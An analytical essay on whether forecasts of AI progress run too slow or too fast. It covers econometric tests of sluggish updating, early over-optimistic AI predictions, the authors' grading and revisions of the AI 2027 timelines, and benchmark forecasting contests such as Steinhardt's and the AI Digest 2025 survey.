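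Suppose sluggish forecasters are twice as likely as rational ones to show an unbroken rise in their forecasts. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a forecaster was sluggish should raise that to 67% after seeing such a rise. A critic who already suspected sluggishness on other grounds would end up fairly confident. But the critic can't count each forecaster as separate evidence, because when every release is strong, prompt and late forecasters all raise their forecasts. A hundred forecasts rising together are therefore little better evidence of sluggishness than a few.

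How much weight the drift deserves also depends on how often forecasters update too slowly. Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters more often err the other way, by being overconfident and overreacting to recent news.

People who moved early may also give themselves too much credit when others later move towards their view. In another of Lewis's examples, a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, and an overconfident forecaster gives 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the crowd ends up moving towards the overconfident forecaster, who looks far-sighted. But the overconfident forecaster's Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because the larger penalty on the one miss outweighs the small gains on the other nine.

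To tell whether a drifting forecaster is slow to update, Lewis suggests checking the calibration of their first forecasts and later revisions separately. If the first forecasts are well calibrated but the later ones are increasingly too timid, the forecaster is not keeping up with the news. This check requires a long record over many questions. Economists have developed three sharper tests.

### Whether one revision predicts the next

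Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. One consequence is that past revisions shouldn't predict later ones. If Fₜ is the forecast at time t, and each forecast is of the same final quantity, the test estimates b in

Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ = a + b(Fₜ₋₁ − Fₜ₋₂) + error

An efficient forecaster has b = 0. A positive b means that a rise tends to follow a rise.

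A forecaster might act on half of each month's news at once and on the other half a month later. News that justifies a rise of ten points would then raise the forecast by five points now and five the next month. If the news is unpredictable and equally variable from month to month, b will be 0.5, so a four-point rise in the forecast can be expected to be followed by a two-point rise the next month.

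Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests. This is good evidence that slow revision is common, at least in published forecasts of that kind, although many of the results may share causes.

The test needs many sequences of at least three successive forecasts of the same quantity, but it does not need the outcome. Researchers can therefore apply it to forecasts of HLMI, which nobody can score yet, as long as the forecasters give means or probabilities rather than medians. The test is easy to misuse on a single history, though. The two-trend forecaster's revisions were all upward, by 6.7, 5.3 and 3.6 hours, even though the forecaster was not slow to update. The correlation between successive revisions is zero only when the other possible histories, which include large falls, are counted too.

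### Whether the last revision predicts the final error

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), compared revisions with outcomes instead. If x is the eventual result, their regression is

x − Fₜ = a + b(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + error

The left side is the final error, which is positive when the forecast was too low. The coefficient b is positive if forecasters who have just raised a forecast still tend to end up too low, meaning they under-reacted, and negative if they tend to end up too high, meaning they over-reacted.

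Suppose the forecast of a time horizon stands at 40 hours, and new evidence justifies 50. A forecaster who goes only to 45 will on average be five hours too low after a revision of five hours, so b = 1. A forecaster who leaps to 60 will on average be ten hours too high after a revision of 20, so b = −0.5. In general, for someone who starts from a sound forecast and always makes a fraction k of the justified revision,

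b = (1 − k) / k

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found b = 1.2 for the average forecast of US inflation. By this formula, the average moved about 45% as far as the news justified.

The test needs many cases, each with two successive forecasts and the outcome. Nobody can run it on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but researchers could run it on benchmark questions that have closed, if the site or survey kept the earlier forecasts.

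The result depends on whether the forecasts are individual or averaged. Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression on both, using two surveys with about 40 forecasters each. For the average forecast, b was positive in 17 of the 22 series, which is under-reaction. For individual forecasters, b was negative in 14 of the 22, which is over-reaction, but individuals also under-reacted in some series, including short-term interest rates and unemployment. By fitting a model to the data, they estimated that individuals typically react to news about 50% more strongly than they should.

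The two findings are compatible because forecasters see different news. Suppose a new result justifies a rise from 40 hours to 50, but only half the panel notices it. Those who notice go to 54, and the rest stay at 40. The average rises to 47, so it under-reacts by three hours, although everyone who moved over-reacted by four. Outdated price targets slow the analysts' consensus in much the same way.

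Most published AI forecasts are medians of a panel or a crowd, and a median can be slow to update even when its members are not. Telling each member to react more strongly could make their individual forecasts worse. It may help more if they look at one another's evidence more often.

Careless answers can distort the individual results. If someone types too high a number, their revision rises and their final error becomes more negative, so b falls even if they never over-reacted. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing revisions of the forecast for one quarter with errors in the forecast for another, and still found over-reaction. Surveys of AI researchers would need a similar check, especially if people answer quickly.

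### Whether forecasters move as much as they learn

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds ought to be getting more certain. For a probability p, they measure the two things as

movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is largest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Too much movement suggests that the forecaster over-reacts or neglects earlier evidence. Too little suggests that the forecaster under-reacts or tends to read new evidence as support for an existing view.

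They illustrate this with the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads. This probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0%, and the total movement is 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, it falls to 0%, and the movement is 1/16. The first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

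In the two-trend example, the path 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% has a movement of 0.053, while uncertainty falls by 0.151. A perfectly rational forecaster has moved about a third as much as the formula would suggest. The path 50%, 25%, 40%, 18% has a movement of 0.133 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.101, which is more movement than the formula would suggest. Movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal only on average over all the histories that could have happened.

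Augenblick and Rabin also prove that a single sequence of forecasts can show that someone moves too much. For example, a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 5, which would take more than 20 swings of 50 points each. But no single sequence of very small movements, from an AI forecaster or anyone else, is enough to reject rationality, because the forecaster may have been allowing for a large reversal that never came.

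Detecting sluggishness therefore takes many sequences. As a rule of thumb, they advise using the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% and runs until the answer is known contributes 0.25 on average, so 12 would be enough. A question that starts at 10% contributes only 0.09, so 34 would be needed. The questions' outcomes should also have different causes, and those of AI benchmark questions mostly don't.

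The test also needs probabilities of yes-or-no events, recorded over time. Single-number forecasts, such as the expected time horizon at the end of the year, are not enough, because a large revision may be more reasonable for someone who was very unsure than for someone who was not. Organisers would also have to ask forecasters for their range.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, the opposite of sluggishness. On a large sports-betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were about equal once the researchers removed very rapid price changes that looked like trading noise. Neither result is about AI, but both make it harder to assume that people who forecast public events usually update too slowly.

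### When rational learners fail the tests

A forecaster who reasons well from a mistaken starting point can still fail all three tests. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, simulated forecasters who followed Bayes' rule exactly but did not know what process drove US interest rates. The simulated forecasters began in 1951 with fairly open beliefs and learned from each quarter's figures. For decades, their forecasts were biased and their revisions predicted their errors, as with the real professionals.

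The researchers then ran simulations in which they knew the true process. Forecasters who began by expecting changes in interest rates to fade faster than they really did under-reacted, and those who began by expecting changes to last longer than they did over-reacted. Forecasters whose starting beliefs were centred on the truth did neither. After 70 years of data, those with the wrong starting beliefs were still far from the truth. People learn much faster about things that repeat, such as the daily and yearly cycles of the weather. Basil Halperin, who has written about what financial markets imply for AI, cites this work as a reason not to treat predictable revisions as irrational in general.

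AI progress is more like interest rates than the weather. A forecaster who initially expected bursts of progress to fade would treat each fast year as temporary, and could keep revising upwards for a long time without any error of reasoning. Whether that excuses a forecaster depends on how reasonable the initial belief was. Expecting a return to the slow trend was reasonable in early 2025, but it is harder to excuse in the experts who answered LEAP's question in spring 2026.

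## The case that forecasts miss in both directions

The forecasts discussed so far were mostly too low, but many early AI forecasts were far too high. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who helped found MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Computation* that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985 without such machines. Minsky's is vaguer, but thirty years after his forecast, computers still could not hold a conversation, though one had beaten the world chess champion.

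Later forecasters tried to replace intuition with a calculation of when computers would match the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that supercomputers would do so in 2010. By 1999 he had postponed the date by 30 years, to 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares his forecast with two others made with much the same method. Ray Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept to a 50% chance by 2028 since 2001. Both dates are still in the future.

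### Whether human-level AI is always twenty years away

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, the most common range by a clear margin. People often cite this as proof that AI is always twenty years away.

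Someone who said "twenty years" every year would be moving the date a year later each time. Anyone could predict those revisions, so the forecast would fail the martingale test, but by being too early rather than too late. Armstrong and Sotala's data cannot show that anybody did this, because most of the predictions came from different people, each speaking once, and almost two-thirds fell outside the range. The sample probably also leans towards early dates, because someone who thinks AI is two centuries off has little reason to publish a date. Kurzweil and Legg are counterexamples, since their dates were almost 30 years away when they chose them and are now two or three years away.

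Armstrong and Sotala had also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found that they had misread a column in their own spreadsheet. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether the person was an expert. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by profession, people trying to build general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The cluster at 15 to 25 years remained after the correction, but some groups were more overoptimistic than others.

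### What company leaders said would happen

Some leaders of large AI companies have made short-term forecasts that can already be checked. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Six months later that was not true of software in general. In October 2025 Amodei said that it was true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. He hadn't specified in March whose code he meant, so the forecast's supporters and critics could both feel vindicated.

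Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, struggled to gain wide use. Coding agents did much better. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025 and over $2.5 billion by the following February. Altman was roughly right about programmers and early about most other workers, though the word "might" makes his forecast hard to prove wrong.

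Anthropic's boldest forecast, made in March 2025, is still unresolved. The company expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research predicts that this will be clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. It also notes that some of Anthropic's statements imply a probability above 50% without quite giving one. But Redwood's own forecast was only that AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies by early 2027. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, estimated that overall progress, not just engineering, was at about twice its historical rate. A company's forecast can therefore be too early while its critics' forecasts for the same period are too cautious.

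Incentives could explain the slight over-optimism Todd found among company leaders, since a chief executive who is raising money has more to gain from predicting an early date than a late one.

### A forecasting record of 59 predictions

Yes-or-no predictions have a more mixed record. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field from Air Street Press, has published predictions for the following year since 2018 and publicly grades them. Of the 59 graded so far, 53% came true, or 66% with partial credit. Ten for 2026 are still open. The report correctly predicted in 2020 that attention-based networks, until then used mainly for language, would become the best systems for computer vision. It also correctly predicted that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests, which DeepSeek-R1 did three months later.

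A hit rate of 53% does not show whether the forecasters were too bold. They attach no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and they grade their own predictions. Some predictions are about business rather than capability, such as the correct one that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. The score also falls when a predicted breakthrough fails to arrive, but not when one arrives that nobody on the team predicted. Numerical forecasts are a fairer test of whether errors run both ways.

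### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains many such numbers, and two of its authors have graded them. Their main measure is a pace multiplier, which in effect divides the time a change took in the scenario by the time it took in the world. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario, 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI was worth about $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario's largest company reached $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months, until October, so the multiplier for that item is about a third.

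In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They got 58% to 66% by averaging within each category of prediction and then across categories. Giving every prediction equal weight produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they consider a worse guide. The two methods give different results when some categories hold many more predictions than others. For example, if four predictions about computing power were on schedule and one about AI's effect on research were running at 20% of the predicted pace, the average over predictions would be 84%, but the average over the two categories would be 60%.

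*AI 2027* overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue. It forecast 85% by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and the best score was 74.5%. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, it forecast 65%, but the best score by mid-July was 45%, according to *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), an early outside check. OpenAI was earning at an annual rate of about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion. By September 2026 the gap was much larger, with Anthropic earning about $65 billion against the $38 billion forecast for the leading company.

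The result for METR's time horizon depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a typical path from the forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, which contained an error.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% rested mostly on benchmark scores and data centres. The authors estimated that uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. Part of that shortfall arose because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025. One author replied that revenue had since passed the scenario's figures.

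In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. The rise may not all reflect faster progress, because the August figure leaves out old predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. Those forecasts were among the worst misses, so removing them would raise the average by itself.

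A slower pace pushes back the scenario's dates. In the scenario, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, or months 21 to 33 after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump would run from month 32 to month 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from month 28 to month 44, or August 2027 to December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo pushed their own window back to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

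### The most likely year and the middle year

Whether *AI 2027* was too early depends on what the title meant. For its authors, 2027 was the modal year, the one they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. The mode and median differ whenever a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 5% chance by the end of 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the chance by the end of 2027 is 23%.

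Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author of the scenario, said at launch that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that other members' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The co-author suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, meaning that events would move faster only about a fifth of the time. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland said that the team had tried to choose the most likely option for the main developments but had to fill in details that were individually unlikely. He gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs adopt in the story.

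Newspapers later mistook this difference for a large revision. Around the start of 2026, the *Guardian* and others reported that the team had pushed its dates back, but they had compared the old most likely year with a new median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected the error and published the medians that the authors had held over the years. The organisation, which Kokotajlo leads, had changed its forecasts, but by less than the headlines suggested.

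### Out and back in nineteen months

A fair comparison has to use one milestone at a time. The AI Futures Project defines "AGI" as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The automated coder milestone is a lower bar, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives each author's median. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the April change in the AGI dates only as about a year and a half, so the last two AGI entries are approximate.

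| Forecast made | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

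In April 2025 the team had instead forecast a "superhuman coder", a somewhat harder milestone than the automated coder, and Lifland's median for it was 2030. The easier milestone should come no later than the harder one, so Lifland's date for automated coding must have moved at least a year or two later before it moved earlier again.

In August 2026 the medians moved slightly earlier again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, moved them much earlier. It concentrated on the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the boldest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed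 down. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

### Over-reaction, learning or a new model

The move to later dates in 2025 came mostly from a new model. Under Lifland's median settings, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its replacement predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years of the difference to giving AI less credit for speeding up research before it could fully automate coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled research effort would double the rate of progress indefinitely, and a bug had exaggerated the speed-up further. Another two years came from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff, and from counting the computing power that experiments need. The last year came from new settings for the time horizon, including 0.6 years for slower progress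 than the forecasters had expected.

About an eighth of the shift came from a recent result that had disappointed the forecasters. The model's omission of diminishing returns was already a mistake in April 2025, and they could have found it without any news. Neither under-reaction nor over-reaction describes that kind of revision well. Lifland had partly allowed for it by setting a personal median of 2030 when the model's was December 2028, reasoning that models in general contain mistakes.

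New evidence accounted for more of the change in forecasts in early 2026. METR had recalculated its time horizons, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a steady four-month doubling time, that judgment alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

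Some of this revision was foreseeable, by Kokotajlo's own account. On 30 December 2025, Kokotajlo reported having private information that pointed to shorter timelines and expecting the next update to go that way, but left the median unchanged. This was a small under-reaction. Kokotajlo had also thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

The August revision contains a similar discount. It had begun to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Anthropic's staff had reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The revision lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest model had been unusually strong, and Kokotajlo then used five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. If uplift starts at 2 and an automated coder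 requires 20, a five-month doubling time gives an automated coder in May 2028, and a 3.5-month doubling time gives one in November 2027. Some discount was sensible, because staff surveys probably do exaggerate.

Kokotajlo was also reassured that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same date. But the same people had chosen the settings for all three and acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, so the agreement was weaker support than it looked. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a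 4% chance of reaching that multiplier by November.

A surprise of that size can mean that the world has moved fast, that the model was wrong or that the measurement is off. One of the authors' methods was to keep only those simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. This takes the measurement as settled. Suppose instead that a true speed-up of 1.7 or more had a 4% chance beforehand, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it were not. The chance that it is real, given the report, is

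0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.05) = 40%

The paper also used simpler extrapolations that did not depend on the filtered model, and these gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. It examined why its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that people have over-reacted. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later began to doubt how much of the speed-up came from AI. If Anthropic had doubled the growth of its computing power for experiments, that alone could have raised the pace by a factor of 1.24. Such a doubling is quite likely, because a company has good reason to give more computing power to researchers who become more productive. For AI to explain the whole speed-up, each researcher's output would have to rise about sevenfold, which would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of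 its researchers than its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep the newest models rather than go back to an older one. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a gain of about 1.3 times.

The same essay separates the November post's revised date for a superhuman AI researcher from its revised date for AGI. The first has much better support, because METR measured AI's effect on AI research. Whether such a researcher would soon match top experts in everything else depends on matters METR did not study, such as how quickly companies can collect data in other fields. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He moved strongly towards expecting early automation of AI research, because AI was better at research and improving faster than he had realised, but only moderately towards the view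 that progress would then accelerate by itself.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. But Mowshowitz also thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same pace for months.

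Moving a forecast later and then earlier again does not by itself show over-reaction. If forecasters were over-reacting, each revision would tend to reverse the last, but Kokotajlo's medians moved later four times in a row during 2025 and early 2026 before they moved earlier. An outside check from July 2025 is a clearer case of over-reaction. Three and a half months after publication, it used two benchmarks to suggest that the whole timetable might run at half speed, putting self-improving AI in 2029. A co-author agreed that the results justified slightly longer timelines but thought the post drew too much from a few early data points.

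### Bold groups and late groups

People who think forecasts trail progress can reply that the early and late forecasts came from different people, so the errors don't cancel. Simon, Minsky and the company leaders expected advances sooner than they came, while superforecasters, the public and most AI experts have recently expected them later than they came.

The direction of the errors also differs by subject. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, forecasters slightly overestimated progress on some benchmarks but, as Lifland and Kokotajlo note, predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. *AI 2027* made the same two kinds of error.

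Forecasters don't stay in one group either. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, then moved earlier in five consecutive revisions, reaching 2031 in April 2025. Lifland attributed the 2022 revision to having "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, and a later one partly to faster progress than expected. Lifland's total shift of 29 years in about four years was much larger than the swing over the next nineteen months.

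## Benchmark forecasts compared with the scores that followed

Since 2019, at least five projects have collected forecasts of benchmark scores and compared them with the results. The forecasters ranged from members of the public to AI researchers.

### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, opened a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores, and the prizes totaled $5,000 per benchmark.

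Two of the benchmarks tested language models: Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), the exam of academic knowledge, and MATH, a collection of problems from high-school mathematics contests. The third tested how well systems recognise actions in short video clips, and the fourth tested how well they recognise small images altered slightly to fool them.

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasting contest opened. Contestants expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper. The best score reached 50.3%. Contestants expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it rose to 68%. Systems did somewhat better than forecast on video clips and somewhat worse on altered images, but contestants had given both results a reasonable chance.

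The 50.3% result came out on the last day that counted for the 2022 forecast, so a one-day delay would have made that forecast look much better. The forecast of the pace would still have been wrong, because contestants did not expect the best score to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that prediction surprisingly bold.

The narrow forecasts were partly due to the contest website, which limited how widely contestants could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, a contestant, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit alone explained why the MMLU result fell outside his range. But he thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would pass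 50% by 2026.

The contestants had little evidence to work from. Researchers had tried only two kinds of model on MATH, and neither had written out its working before answering, as later models did. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Results on other new benchmarks would have suggested more caution about expecting slow progress. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication.

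In mid-2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. One person's two forecasts are a small sample, but they suggest that a year of results was enough for forecasters to correct the pace of progress they expected on a test they already knew.

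The gap between language and other subjects also appeared in a larger set of questions on Metaculus. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress in 2019, with cash prizes, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the crowd's forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but they underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, though chance could explain the difference. Some of the overestimates had little to do with AI, such as those for the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations.

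The Metaculus crowd did worse on these questions than on the site's numerical questions overall. Its average log score, which is higher when a forecaster places more probability near the result, was 0.70, compared with 2.17. A forecaster who spread probability evenly over the whole range would have scored zero.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, argued with one another and revised their answers. The record MATH score came out in the first month, so participants had plenty of time to take it into account.

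By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group gave to four AI results, including results on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, and in the Olympiad, the annual mathematics contest for the best high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in the Olympiad in July 2025.

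| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the probabilities of AI doing at least as well as it did, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many unrelated questions. Both groups were far below that, superforecasters more so. The four results share a cause, so they amount to little more than one surprise. Still, experts gave each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Experts anticipated the QuALITY result, giving it 43.5%, and came close to anticipating the MMLU result, giving it 25%. Superforecasters anticipated none of the four, except possibly QuALITY.

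Low expectations about spending may have contributed. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. The experts started much higher and lowered their estimate after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence forecast that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

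Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

Many of the questions suited those rules. Some concerned rare events that did not happen, such as those involving nuclear or biological weapons. A person who gives such an event a 5% chance has a Brier score of 0.0025 if it doesn't happen, while the no-change rule scores a perfect zero. Other questions concerned quantities that change slowly. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and climate experts expected 0.60 million. The result was 0.01 million, so a forecaster who expected almost no growth would have beaten both groups.

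The no-change rule would have done very badly on AI. In Steinhardt's contest it would have predicted 6.9% on MATH, even further from the actual 50.3% than the contestants' forecast. Only four of the 38 questions were about AI, too few for the rule's errors on them to outweigh its advantage on the rest, so its overall win is no reason to expect AI scores to stay the same. The trend rule is harder to dismiss, because taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation and still didn't beat it.

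### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 for AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. They were readers and followers of the site, and they answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than most researchers did, so they were unlikely to be too cautious.

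Five of the forecast questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench contains seven open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches an engineer's reference solution. Cybench contains 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The results below come from a later analysis by Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
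| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges did, close to the ideal of 80%.

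The RE-Bench hit is less certain than it looks, because the result covers only five of the seven problems and nobody had tested some of the strongest models. The FrontierMath hit can be explained by OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model on 20 December, about three weeks into the survey. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved roughly a quarter of the problems, up from a previous best of 2%.

People who answered before the announcement gave a median about 30 points below the eventual result, and o3 had already passed that median before 2025 began. Those who answered afterwards gave a median about 10 points too high. The survey's overall median of 40% was accurate because these errors offset each other. If the announcement had come two weeks earlier or later, the same people's median might have been clearly wrong.

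The two groups of respondents were different people, so we can't tell how much any individual revised their forecast. As a whole, the forecasts moved about 40 points when 30 would have been right. Part of the excess came from the o3 score respondents were reacting to, which OpenAI had measured itself. Epoch AI's own best measurement of the model was only 18.7%. Epoch AI's analyst had also expected more than 50%, and later attributed this partly to giving o3 too much weight.

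The o3 announcement had a similar effect on forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reported 71.7%, but that was the best of five attempts at each task. AI Digest counted only single attempts, so the highest score it recognised at the end of December was 62%. Some respondents started from 72% and expected scores to approach 100% within a year.

AI Digest gave respondents too low a starting score for Cybench. It told them that the best system solved 35% of the tasks, not knowing that the US government's AI safety institute had measured another system at 45%. The median forecast of 62% implied that the odds of solving a task would triple. Tripling the odds from 45% gives about 71%, so the low starting score accounts for roughly half of the forecast's 20-point shortfall. Some respondents also wrongly expected companies to hold back high scores on a hacking test for fear of looking dangerous.

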